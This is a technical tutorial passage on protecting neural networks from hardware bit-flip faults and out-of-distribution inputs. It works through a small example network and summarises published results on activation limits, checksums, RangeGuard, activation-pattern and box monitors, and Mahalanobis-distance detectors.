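Suppose engineers set the example network's limits from the three class A training inputs and (0.6, 0.6). The hidden layer's values on these inputs lie between 0 and 0.8. When h2 jumps to 6.8 × 10^37, Ranger replaces it with 0.8, which gives y = 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, still the wrong class. Clipping replaces it with 0, which gives y = −0.3 and restores class B.

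The input (1.0, 0.8) gives the opposite result. Its activations are (0.2, 0.8, 0.3), so y is 0.3 and the answer is class A. If the same bit flips in h2, Ranger restores 0.8, while clipping gives y = −0.5 and class B. Clipping suits layers whose values are mostly near zero, and capping those where large values are normal.

An unfamiliar input can also produce activations that exceed the limits, just as it can produce activations that fall outside a box, so an alarm alone doesn't prove that the hardware failed. Running the same input again helps identify the cause, because a temporary fault in an activation disappears while an unfamiliar input triggers the alarm again. A corrupted weight also triggers the alarm again, until the system reloads the weights from a clean copy.

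### Tests on three image classifiers

*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) bases a safety argument on this technique. The researchers, from Intel and the University of British Columbia, tested three image classifiers: ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They set the limits using 143,000 training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on 1,000 other images from 20 classes. The lower limit was always zero, and the upper limit varied by layer, from 1 to 45 in ResNet-50 and from 20 to 360 in VGG-16.

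They injected weight faults, which flip a bit in a stored weight, and neuron faults, which flip a bit in a layer's output. For the detection tests, they flipped one randomly chosen bit out of 32 for each image, 10,000 times, and repeated the experiment ten times. Most flips did no harm, and only 1.3% to 2.4% turned a correct answer into a wrong one without producing an invalid number.

Precision here is the share of alarms where a fault had changed the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers that triggered an alarm. Both exclude runs that produced infinity or NaN, which the system detects separately.

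| Network | Weight faults: precision | Weight faults: recall | Neuron faults: precision | Neuron faults: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| VGG-16 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.820 | 1.000 |
| AlexNet | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.913 | 0.994 |

Recall is high because nearly all the harmful flips created huge values. Flips in the highest exponent bit caused more than 99% of the wrong answers from weight faults. Precision is lower for neuron faults in VGG-16 because many flips there pushed a value over the limit without changing the answer. The hardware had still failed in those cases, so these detections differ from false alarms on fault-free inputs.

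The limits raised no alarm on the fault-free test images, but with only 1,000 images, a false alarm rate of up to about 0.3% could easily go unnoticed. At 30 images per second, that would mean up to 7,800 false alarms a day. Capping a value that is slightly above its limit would rarely matter, but a car could not stop for every alarm.

For the repair tests, Geissler and colleagues flipped only the sign and exponent bits, which made harmful faults about four times as common. Because a device loads its weights once, they kept each of 500 weight-fault configurations in place for all 1,000 images. They drew new neuron faults for every image. With ten faults per image and no protection, at least 50% of answers became wrong when the faults were in weights, and at least 32% when they were in neurons.

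Clipping reduced these rates to about 1% or less for weight faults and below 0.5% for neuron faults. A new method called Backflip did about as well. It uses the size of the faulty value to guess which bit flipped, then substitutes 0, 2 or the upper limit. Ranger was much less effective against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. One bad weight can push a large part of a layer's output over the limit, and Ranger sets all those values to that limit, where they still look like a strong signal.

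### The safety argument and its assumptions

The argument has three goals: detect the faults, repair their effects, and show that the remaining errors are no more dangerous than before. Geissler and colleagues combine them in a formula for each fault type i:

- P_loss(i) = P_failure(i) × [(1 − P_detection(i)) + (1 − P_mitigation(i))]
- Risk = sum over i of P_loss(i) × Severity(i)

P_failure is the chance that the fault occurs, which the limits cannot change. If detection works 99.7% of the time and repair works 99% of the time, the term in brackets is 0.003 + 0.01 = 0.013. This is a conservative estimate because it counts a fault twice when both detection and repair fail.

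Geissler and colleagues estimate P_detection indirectly, from the share of alarms that accompany a wrong answer or an invalid number, which is close to precision. Recall would fit better because undetected faults cause the harm. The choice hardly matters for weight faults, but for neuron faults in VGG-16, their measure gives 0.83 and recall gives 1.0.

To assess severity, the team retrained ResNet-50 on traffic camera images with 11 classes, including pedestrians, cars and background. They treated an error as critical if it moved an object into a less vulnerable group, for example from pedestrian to car or from car to background. With weight faults, the most frequent critical error was classifying a pedestrian as a car, and Clipping and Backflip prevented more than 99% of these errors. With neuron faults, they prevented more than 91% of the most frequent critical errors. Among the errors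 that remained, the share that were critical was similar to or lower than in the unprotected network.

The argument holds only under certain assumptions:

- **Number format:** The tests used 32-bit floating point. The results should extend to bfloat16, which also has eight exponent bits, but not automatically to formats with fewer exponent bits or none.
- **Flipped bits:** The repair results cover only the sign and exponent bits. This probably loses little, because no mantissa flip changed an answer in the detection tests.
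- **Fault location:** Faults strike weights and layer outputs at random, with every location equally likely.
- **Invalid numbers:** When infinity or NaN appears, the system has a fallback or enough time to run the network again. With ten weight faults, this still happened in 22% of VGG-16 runs and 26% of AlexNet runs despite the limits.
- **Data:** The images used to set the limits represent those the network will meet in operation.

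### Faults that stay within the limits

Activation limits miss corrupted values that stay within the normal range. For the input (0.6, 0.6), flipping the lowest exponent bit of h2 changes it from 0.2 to 0.4. The new value is well below the limit of 0.8, but it raises y to 0.1 and changes the answer to class A. The limits also miss a flip that shrinks a large activation almost to zero, since zero is a normal value after ReLU.

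The problem is worse in quantised networks. If the limits match the quantisation range, no bit flip can push a stored 8-bit activation past them, because the format has no code for a larger value. For example, with a range of 0 to 0.8, h2 = 0.2 is stored as the integer 64. Flipping its highest bit gives 192, which stands for about 0.6, and y becomes about 0.3, which is again the wrong answer.

In the tests by Geissler and colleagues, at most about 2 in 10,000 runs that stayed within the limits gave a wrong answer. Real faults are more varied than single bit flips in stored numbers. Ma and colleagues compared 15 faulty machines from a cloud provider with healthy ones during training. Nine of the faulty machines produced wrong values in the forward calculation of attention layers, which a model also performs in use. On one machine, the average error among wrong values reached more than 1,000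 times the correct value. On three others, it never exceeded about three times the correct value, and an error of that size can easily leave a value within the layer's normal range.

A check on a number's size can miss faults that put a correct number in the wrong place. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the registers that graphics processor instructions use and examined 200 cases of silent corruption in language models. Numerical errors caused 89% of them. The other 11% came from corrupted memory addresses, which made the processor read or write in the wrong place.

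### Comparing whole distributions

A broader check compares the distribution of activations with the one recorded on fault-free data. *Silent Data Corruptions in AI Systems* (Jiao, Lin and colleagues at Meta, 2024) summarises one such method, Dr. DNA, which selects random neurons in each layer and builds a histogram of each one's values. During use, it combines three measurements into an abnormality score: how rare each selected neuron's value is, how far the layer's overall distribution has shifted, and whether any value exceeds the recorded limits. If the score is too high, the system stops the calculation early.

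Across ten vision models and four error types, Dr. DNA detected 95% of silent corruptions on average, with 3% false positives. A plain check of minimum and maximum values detected 73%, with 7% false positives. The 73% is far below the recall Geissler and colleagues measured, but the networks and fault types differed, so we can't determine from these two studies how good plain limits are. Even a 3% false positive rate would be high for continuous use. If that rate applies to fault-free images, checking 30 camera images per second would produce almost one false alarm every second.

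*A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection* (2023) reduces the comparison to quantiles, the values below which a given share of activations fall. In most cases, one quantile in each of two layers was enough, with precision up to about 96% and recall up to about 98%. The check usually increased running time by 0.3% to 1.6%. It also detects corrupted inputs, so hardware is not necessarily the cause of an alarm.

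### Checking the arithmetic with checksums

A checksum tests whether a calculation was correct, whether or not its result looks normal. When a layer multiplies matrices A and B to get C, the sum of all the numbers in C must equal the total found by multiplying each column sum of A by the matching row sum of B and adding the products. Comparing the two totals reveals many errors and takes little extra computation.

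In the example network, the three weighted sums in the hidden layer must add up to 2x1 + x2 − 1.5. For the input (0.6, 0.6), the total is 0.3, which matches 0 + 0.2 + 0.1. If a fault changes 0.2 to 0.4, the total becomes 0.5 and the check detects the fault, even though every value is within its limits. Engineers have to apply this check before ReLU, because the equation no longer holds once ReLU has set negative sums to zero. They also have to allow a small tolerance for rounding.

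Attention layers are harder to check because they contain softmax, which turns scores into weights that add up to one. Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, derive one checksum for the output of the whole attention layer. In simulated hardware, it detected 97% to 99% of single faults and missed 0.3% to 0.5%. The remainder were false positives. The extra circuits increased chip area by 5.3% and energy use by less than 1.9%. However, the check can miss an error already present in an attention score, because the predicted checksum and the real output both use that score.

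*FT-Transformer* (2025) builds checksums into attention software at an average overhead of 13.9%, whereas activation limits usually add less than 1% in convolutional networks. A failed checksum may also require repeating the calculation, and *ReaLM* (2025) rates classical checksums high for detection but low for recovery efficiency. Huang and colleagues suggest using checksums only in layers that keep or reduce the number of values, because layers that increase it tend to dampen errors.

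Another option is to run every operation twice and compare the results. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, does this during language model training. It keeps the extra time to 3% to 14% by using calculations that training already repeats and time when the processors are idle. A network in operation has no such repeated calculations to reuse.

### Why image limits transfer poorly to language models

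Flipping an exponent bit changes a number in the same way in every network. Chai and colleagues found that flipping the highest exponent bit silently corrupted the output in 23% to 24% of runs on two language models, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits. Activation limits can therefore help language models too, but engineers cannot simply reuse the values, layers and repair rules that worked for image classifiers.

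*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons. Some layers of a language model normally produce a few activations in the thousands while most stay near zero. Setting such a large value to zero after a fault can do more damage than capping it. Ranger protects only the activation functions and leaves the most vulnerable linear layers uncovered. On Llama2-7B with mathematics problems, Ranger reduced the rate of wrong answers by only 0.28%.

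The limits also depend heavily on the text used to set them. When Sun and colleagues protected a model with limits from a different data set, 1.1% to 1.8% of its previously correct answers became wrong without any hardware fault. The test used only 50 questions, so these figures are uncertain. But an unprotected model gave wrong answers in only 0.9% to 3% of runs with a single bit flip, and such runs are rare, so badly chosen limits could cause far more errors than they prevent. Setting limits with suitable data took 4.7 to 217.5 hours on one graphics processor.

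FT2 instead sets its limits while the model generates each answer. It records the activations for the first token, doubles their range, and caps later values at the new limits. Without the doubling, the protected model made more errors than the unprotected one. FT2 covers only layers whose output reaches the next linear layer without scaling or an activation function in between. Across seven models and more than 11 million injected faults, it reduced wrong answers by 93% on average and took 3.4% more time.

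The method's weak point is the first token, which has no limits yet. Sun and colleagues argue that the danger is small because this stage takes less than 9% of the running time and the first token is often a filler such as "the". Huang and colleagues, however, found in their tests that faults while the model reads the prompt or generates the first token did more damage than later ones. They propose generating that token twice and comparing the results. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement, since the first token of a multiple-choice answer can be the answer itself.

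Checking the output text afterwards is a poor substitute for activation limits. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, injected bit flips into the weights of models solving mathematics and programming problems. At low error rates, most corrupted answers were fluent but had faulty reasoning. Obvious nonsense dominated only at higher rates.

### RangeGuard

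Ko and colleagues found that two Llama language models lost accuracy at error rates 100 to 1,000 times lower than ResNet-50 did. Part of this gap is due to size, because a model with more than 40 times as many weights has more than 40 times as many bit flips at the same error rate per bit. They also suspect that attention and residual connections make each large error more harmful.

RangeGuard moves the check from the network's layers into the memory hardware. It divides numbers into ranges, such as below 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8, and 8 or more. When the processor stores a block of values, RangeGuard computes an error-correcting code from their ranges and puts it in the spare bits that graphics memory already provides. When the processor reads the block, RangeGuard works out the ranges again. If a value has moved to another range, the code identifies the original range, and the hardware replaces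 the value with a typical one from that range.

This detects some errors that layer limits miss. If an activation of 5 shrinks almost to zero, it stays within the layer's limits but moves to a different range. A change from 0.2 to 0.4 still goes undetected, because both values are below 2. The repair is also approximate. In the example network, RangeGuard with these four ranges would replace the corrupted h2 with 0.5, and the input (0.6, 0.6) would still be assigned to class A.

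In larger networks, such small errors usually matter less. In simulations with protection, ResNet-50 and Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to their normal accuracy at error rates up to one flipped bit in 10 million, and Llama-3.2-1B at rates up to one in a million. Without protection, the two Llama models began to fail at around one in 10 billion. Wen and colleagues put typical rates for error-corrected data centre memory at one in 100 billion or lower, but rates in hardware exposed to radiation can reach one in 100,000.

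RangeGuard slowed a simulated graphics processor by only 0.008%, but it needs new circuits in the memory controller, so developers cannot add it to an existing car or aircraft computer as they can add activation limits. It also protects only numbers in memory, so if the processor calculates a wrong value and then stores it, RangeGuard treats that value as correct.

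## Recording activation patterns from training and checking them in operation

A network that runs on fault-free hardware and exactly matches its trained version can still give a wrong answer when an input is unlike its training data. The correct answer is not available during operation, so a monitor can only check for such errors indirectly, by comparing the network's activations with activation patterns or boxes recorded from the training data.

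### A monitor for on-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, turned activation patterns into a monitor for image classifiers. Building and using it takes four steps:

1. Run the training inputs through the finished network again and keep the ones it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, store the activation patterns that these inputs produce in one layer, usually close to the output.
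3. Enlarge each class's set by adding every pattern within a chosen Hamming distance of a stored one. The Hamming distance between two patterns is the number of neurons in which they differ.
4. In operation, look up each new pattern in the set for the class that the network predicts, and raise an alarm if it is missing.

The set must be enlarged because training inputs rarely produce every pattern that acceptable inputs can. In the example network, the input (0.7, 0.6) has activations (0.1, 0.3, 0.1), so its pattern is 111, y is 0.2 and the answer is class A. The record for class A contains only 110, so a monitor without enlargement raises an alarm. With a permitted distance of 1, the set also includes 010, 100 and 111, and the monitor accepts the input. The box for class A still rejects it, because h1 (0.1) is below the lower limit of 0.5 and h3 (0.1) is above the upper limit of 0.

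A distance of 2 would leave out only the pattern 001. That pattern always makes y negative, so the network never assigns it to class A, and the monitor could never raise an alarm for that class. This is less of a problem in larger layers. With 40 neurons there are about a trillion possible patterns, and a distance of 2 adds at most 820 for each stored one.

### Storing the patterns in a decision diagram

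Thousands of training images, each with hundreds of neighbouring patterns, would make a long list to search. Cheng and colleagues instead store each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a flow chart that asks about one neuron at a time. For class A at distance 1, the diagram works like this:

- If h1 and h2 are both on, accept the pattern.
- If h1 and h2 are both off, reject it.
- If only one of them is on, check h3. Accept the pattern if h3 is off and reject it if h3 is on.

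The patterns 100 and 010 lead to the same question about h3, which the diagram stores only once. A lookup needs at most one question per neuron, however many patterns the set contains. To enlarge the set, the program removes the question about one neuron, so that neuron's state no longer matters. It does this separately for each neuron and combines the results, which gives every pattern within distance 1 of a stored pattern.

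A BDD can grow too large to be practical, and its size depends on the order of the questions. Finding the best order is computationally hard, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons. For larger layers, they monitor only the neurons that most affect the predicted class, found from the derivative of the class's output with respect to each neuron. In the last hidden layer, this derivative is usually the weight connecting the neuron to that output.

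In the example network, the weights are 2, 1 and −3, so an engineer who could monitor only two neurons would choose h1 and h3. The monitor would then accept any value of h2, so the input (0.6, 0.1) would pass even though its pattern, 100, fails the full check.

Olber, Radlak and colleagues, in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, store the patterns themselves instead of encoding them in a BDD. Patterns are kept separately for each layer and class, in a data structure that quickly finds the nearest stored pattern. This lets them monitor convolutional layers, which have far too many neurons for a BDD.

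### Fewer alarms, but fewer errors caught

Cheng and colleagues tested their monitor on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The monitor checked the 40 neurons in the last hidden layer of a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. For each permitted distance, they reported what share of images raised an alarm and what share of those the network had misclassified.

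These figures also show how many errors the monitor caught. At distance 0, 7.66% of images raised an alarm, and the network had misclassified 10.70% of those. The monitor therefore caught errors on 0.82% of all images (7.66% × 10.70%), or about 69% of the 1.19% that the network misclassified. The next table repeats the calculation for the other distances and scales the results to 10,000 images.

| Permitted distance | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers | Wrong answers without an alarm | Share of errors caught |
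|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 | 82 | 37 | 69% |
| 1 | 201 | 44 | 75 | 37% |
| 2 | 60 | 19 | 100 | 16% |

Raising the distance from 0 to 2 cuts alarms from 7.66% to 0.6% of images. Alarms also become more informative, since nearly a third of them now occur on misclassified images. But the share of errors the monitor catches falls from about 69% to 16%. Among images that raise no alarm, the error rate rises from 0.4% to 1.0%, which is hardly better than the 1.19% of a network without a monitor.

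The second test used German traffic signs, but the monitor covered only stop signs and tracked a quarter of the 84 neurons in the last hidden layer. With no enlargement, it raised an alarm on 33% of images, far too many for a network with an error rate of 3.27%. With enlargement to distance 3, it raised an alarm on 4.6% of images, and the share of alarms that coincided with a wrong answer rose from 10% to 55%.

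The share of errors caught is unknown here because the published error rate covers all 43 kinds of sign. The number of errors caught fell by about a quarter between distances 0 and 3, a much better trade-off than on MNIST. However, this comparison is weak evidence, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of just 240 images, with eight errors caught at distance 0 and six at distance 3.

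### Boxes and clusters

An on-off pattern treats activations of 0.01 and 100 as the same. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) uses boxes instead, which also work with activation functions other than ReLU. A box stores only two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound, however much training data there is, and checking it takes two comparisons per neuron.

A single box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose the example network has a fourth training input for class A, (1.0, 0.8), with activations (0.2, 0.8, 0.3). One box around the activations of all four inputs has the limits [0.2, 0.8] for h1, [0.1, 0.8] for h2 and [0, 0.3] for h3. The input (0.9, 0.6) gives the activations (0.3, 0.5, 0.1), which lie inside this box although they are not close to those of any of the four training inputs.

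Henzinger and colleagues reduce the empty space by dividing each class's activations into clusters of similar values and drawing a box around each cluster. The monitor accepts an input if its activations fall inside any box for the predicted class. If the first three training inputs form one cluster and the fourth forms another, the monitor rejects (0.9, 0.6). However, the second box is a single point, so the monitor would also reject almost every valid input near (1.0, 0.8) until it had more data.

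To test the method, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a data set and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. On MNIST, boxes in four layers took about 2 seconds to check 10,000 images. The on-off monitor took 17 seconds for one layer, and it ran out of its 8 gigabytes of memory on another network with an 84-neuron layer. Boxes took longer to build, with 159 seconds for clustering and about 8 for drawing the boxes, compared with 48 seconds for the on-off monitor.

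Engineers can also enlarge the boxes. With five digits in training and five held out, a 9% enlargement removed every false alarm. Henzinger and colleagues found this figure using the same test images, so new images could still cause false alarms. The traffic-sign data needed looser clusters and a 10% enlargement from the start because it had fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

More complicated shapes brought little benefit. An octagon is tighter than a box because it adds limits on each pair of neurons. Octagons in one layer took 121 seconds but detected fewer unfamiliar inputs and raised more false alarms than boxes in four layers.

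### Boxes around known errors

The monitors described so far record only correct classifications. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also draws boxes around the activations of training inputs that the network misclassified. If a new input falls only inside a box of correct examples, the monitor accepts it. If it falls inside both kinds of box, the monitor returns "uncertain". It rejects all other inputs.

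This partly addresses a weakness of the simple record for the example network. The input (0.95, 0.3) lies inside the class A box even if its true class is B. If the training data contained similar class B inputs that the network had assigned to A, a box around them would change the result from "accept" to "uncertain". But a well-trained network makes few such errors on its training data. The MNIST network that Wu and colleagues used classified 99.76% of its training images correctly, so it made about 144 errors on 60,000 images, or roughly 14 per digit.

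Wu and colleagues also measure how much of one large box the smaller boxes fill, by dividing the large box into equal cells and calculating the share that the smaller boxes touch. In their worked example, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%, so most of the large box is empty. A low share is desirable only up to a point, because if every cluster contains a single training input, the boxes touch very few cells but reject nearly all new inputs.

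On MNIST, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs, coarse boxes caused very few false alarms but missed many of the pictures. Smaller clusters improved detection for most digits. Clothing is an easy test for a digit classifier because it looks nothing like a digit. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) used the same two data sets and described their own choice as an example of unprincipled data collection.

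### From a yes-or-no check to a score

A box check gives the same result for an input just outside one limit and an input far outside hundreds. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (BBAS; Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces this yes-or-no result with a score, which is either the number of values outside their limits or the total distance by which they fall outside. If a class has several boxes, the method uses the lowest score.

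| Input | Activations | Values outside the class A box | Total distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.3) | (0.65, 0.25, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0.7, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 |
| (0.7, 0.6) | (0.1, 0.3, 0.1) | 2 | 0.5 |

Engineers can then set a threshold on the score instead of redrawing the boxes. When the predicted class is uncertain, BBAS can also compute a score for every class and average the scores, weighting each class by its predicted probability.

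BBAS also changes what the boxes are drawn around. In a convolutional layer, each channel applies one filter across the whole image, so an object that moves sideways changes which neurons are on. Yahiaoui and colleagues therefore record three numbers for each channel: its lowest value, its highest value and the fraction of positions where it is on. They cluster using only the fractions, to avoid working in too many dimensions, and then draw the boxes around all the recorded numbers.

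They compared BBAS with other methods on OpenOOD, a shared set of tests for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so 50% is no better than guessing. "Far" images differ clearly from the training data, while "near" ones show similar scenes with other kinds of object. The table gives results for the averaged distance score and the best of the other methods.

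| Training data | Far: BBAS | Far: best other | Near: BBAS | Near: best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.1% | 93.5% | 90.8% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 82.9% | 80.3% | 81.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | 95.1% | 94.0% | 84.1% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-1K | 95.1% | 96.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |

Boxes thus remain competitive with much newer methods, but near images are still hard to detect, and no competing method is best in every case. Adding earlier layers to the boxes improved detection of far images, but had little effect on detection of near ones or made it worse. On two transformer networks for images, BBAS was the best method for near images and slightly behind the best for far ones.

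### Boxes for a fine-tuned language model

In *LoRA-BAM*, Wu, Duan and colleagues (2025) applied clustered boxes to a language model that they had fine-tuned on medical exam questions using LoRA, which adds small matrices alongside the model's existing weights. The monitor checks the 32 numbers that one of these matrices produces for each question. It extends every side of a box by a multiple of the standard deviation in that cluster, with the multiple chosen so that 95% of familiar questions pass.

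Rewording a question can move its activations out of the box without changing its meaning. The researchers therefore added a term to the fine-tuning that pulls the activations of a question and its paraphrase together. With this term, the monitor rejected 3% of reworded medical questions, 55% of anatomy questions, 91% of nutrition questions and 95% of law questions. Without it, boxes that rejected 9% of the reworded medical questions rejected only 22% of the anatomy questions and 55% of the law questions.

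The extra training was therefore as important as the boxes. The experiment used a small model with half a billion parameters and 100 questions for most subjects. It also counted rejections rather than wrong answers. A model trained on medical questions may answer many anatomy questions correctly, and rejecting those would not be an improvement.

### Allowing for small changes in the input

Enlarging a set of patterns or a box treats all neurons alike, but a small change in the input may affect some neurons strongly and others hardly at all. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where slight changes in daylight caused false alarms. He considered a false alarm rate of about 1% unacceptable for driving.

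His solution is to calculate, for each training input, the lowest and highest values that each neuron could take if every input number changed by up to Δ. A box monitor records these limits instead of the single measured values. An on-off monitor records a neuron as on if its lowest possible value is above zero, and as off if its highest is zero or below. Otherwise it accepts both states. Accepting both requires little extra memory in a BDD, because the diagram can leave out the question about that neuron.

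In the example network, with Δ = 0.05 and the training input (0.8, 0.3), the sum for h1 is 0.5 and can vary by 0.1, so it stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and h1 is always on. The sum for h2 is 0.1 and can also vary by 0.1, so it lies between 0 and 0.2 and h2 may be on or off. The sum for h3 stays below zero. The record for this input therefore includes both 110 and 100.

The other two training inputs add only the pattern 110. After all three inputs, the box is [0.4, 0.9] for h1, [0, 0.4] for h2 and [0, 0] for h3. The pattern record is narrower than the one for Hamming distance 1, which also accepts 010 and 111. It still rejects (0.7, 0.6).

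Cheng proves that a monitor built this way never raises an alarm for an input within Δ of a training input in every coordinate. Some inputs farther away also pass. For example, the input (0.6, 0.1) is 0.2 away from the nearest training input in each coordinate, but it gives (0.5, 0, 0), which now passes both the pattern check and the box check. In a deep network, the calculated limits can become very wide by the time they reach the monitored layer. Engineers can instead apply Δ to the activations of a later layer, but the guarantee then covers changes in those activations, not in the image.

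On the race track, a network planned the vehicle's path from camera images. The robust construction cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. Cheng reports that the monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before, but gives no detection rates. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms rarely raised any alarm.

### What "sound" means for a monitor

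Cheng and colleagues described their 2018 monitor as sound in the formal-methods sense. Each class's set contains at least every pattern that its correctly classified training inputs produced, so an alarm proves that none of those inputs produced the new pattern. They argued that this certainty makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical one, because vehicles will encounter situations on the road that no test data covered.

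However, an alarm proves only that the pattern is outside the record, not that the network's answer is wrong. On MNIST, the network had correctly classified the images behind 684 of the 766 alarms at distance 0, and even at distance 2 it had done so for 41 of 60. Nor does an alarm prove that the pattern never occurred in training. The record omits misclassified training inputs and keeps each class separate, so the pattern may have been common in another class.

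The guarantee also assumes that the same network produced both the recorded patterns and the new one, so quantisation or a hardware fault can make the monitor raise an alarm for an image from the training set.

Henzinger and colleagues make a stronger claim for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. If a monitor with converged boxes rejects an input, the input does not belong to the predicted class. This follows from the definition, but engineers cannot establish convergence from a finite data set, because the next valid input may always fall outside the boxes. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the test images to the record. This necessarily eliminated the false alarms, because a box never rejects an input used to build it.

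Soundness is more directly useful in formal proofs that assume the activations stay inside a recorded box, because an alarm then shows that the assumption has failed. To judge how well a monitor detects wrong answers, engineers need measured rates. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that some out-of-distribution inputs are harmless and some familiar ones are dangerous. They recommend judging a monitor by how well it detects incorrect predictions. On-off patterns can be judged this way from their MNIST results, but the published scores for BBAS and LoRA-BAM measure only how well they separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

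## Measuring statistical distance from training activations

BBAS gives a score of zero to every input inside a box, whether its activations lie in the middle of the recorded range or at the edge. A statistical distance can distinguish between these inputs by measuring how far each activation is from its training average, relative to its usual spread. A car could use this score to slow down at a moderate value and stop at a high one.

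### A distance for one neuron

In the example network, h1 takes the values 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 on the three class A training inputs. These values have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.17. On the input (0.7, 0.6), h1 is 0.1, which is about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Three values are far too few to support a threshold, even though that distance sounds extreme. If h1 followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and engineers knew its true mean and standard deviation, only about 0.4% of acceptable inputs would lie this far out. When they have to estimate both from three values, the figure is about 13%, because three values may happen to lie unusually close together. The estimate is also unstable. Adding the fourth training input from the previous section, (1.0, 0.8), with an h1 value of 0.2, moves the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 0.24, so 0.1 is then only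 1.6 standard deviations away. A realistic threshold needs hundreds or thousands of acceptable inputs, preferably ones that engineers did not use to calculate the mean.

### Mahalanobis distance in each layer

With several neurons, engineers also have to consider which values normally occur together. Suppose two neurons each have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (0.6, 0.6) are ordinary, but (0.6, 0.4) are unusual, even though each value is only one standard deviation from its mean. A box that allows 0.3 to 0.7 for each neuron accepts both pairs. Mahalanobis distance, which takes correlation into account, is 1.0 for the ordinary pair and 4.5 for the unusual one.

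The squared distance from an input x to class c is:

D_c(x)² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x) is the list of activations in a layer, and μ_c is the average list for class c. The covariance matrix Σ contains the variance of each neuron and the covariance of each pair. The symbol ᵀ means that a column of numbers is written as a row, and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of Σ. For a single neuron, D_c(x) is the number of standard deviations between its activation and the mean.

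Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector that later papers often use for comparison. It works as follows:

1. Run the training images through the network and average each class's activations in a layer to get μ_c.
2. Subtract the class average from each image's activations, and calculate one Σ from the differences for all classes together.
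3. For a new input, calculate the squared distance to every class and keep the smallest. The layer's score, M, is this number with a minus sign, so a lower score means a less familiar input.
4. Repeat this for other layers and add up the weighted scores: α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … .

Logistic regression, a simple statistical model, sets the weights α from examples of familiar and unfamiliar images. A layer that doesn't help separate the two kinds of image gets a weight near zero.

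Lee and colleagues tested the detector on a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and used photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold so that 95% of the CIFAR-10 images passed. One version also changed each image slightly to raise its score, which separates familiar from unfamiliar images more clearly but takes extra computation.

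| Version | House numbers detected |
|---|---|
| Last hidden layer only | 54.5% |
| Several layers combined | 91.5% |
| Last hidden layer, with changed images | 92.3% |
| Several layers, with changed images | 96.4% |

These results depend on having examples of the unfamiliar inputs in advance, because Lee and colleagues used 1,000 house-number images to tune the detector. They then tried tuning it with adversarial images instead, which are familiar images altered slightly to make the network give a wrong answer. Detection of house numbers fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. A car manufacturer can't collect examples of every strange object on the road, so the lower figures are a better guide to what to expect.

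### Estimating the covariance of a large layer

Engineers must estimate n(n + 1)/2 different entries from data for the covariance matrix of a layer with n neurons. The last hidden layer in one of Lee and colleagues' networks has 512 neurons, so its matrix has 131,328 different entries. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a separate matrix for each class would have no inverse, and the distance would be undefined.

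One remedy is the shared matrix in step 2, which draws on all 50,000 images. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives the shortage of examples per class as the reason for sharing it. Sharing the matrix assumes that every class varies in the same way. If images of trucks vary more than images of cats, the measured distance will be too large for ordinary trucks and too small for unusual cats.

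Even a shared matrix fails if a neuron never changes. h3 is zero for all three class A training inputs, so its variance is zero and the calculation would divide by zero. Engineers can leave out neurons whose variance is below a small limit, but they then lose the information that h3 should be off, which would be a useful warning for (0.7, 0.6), where h3 is on.

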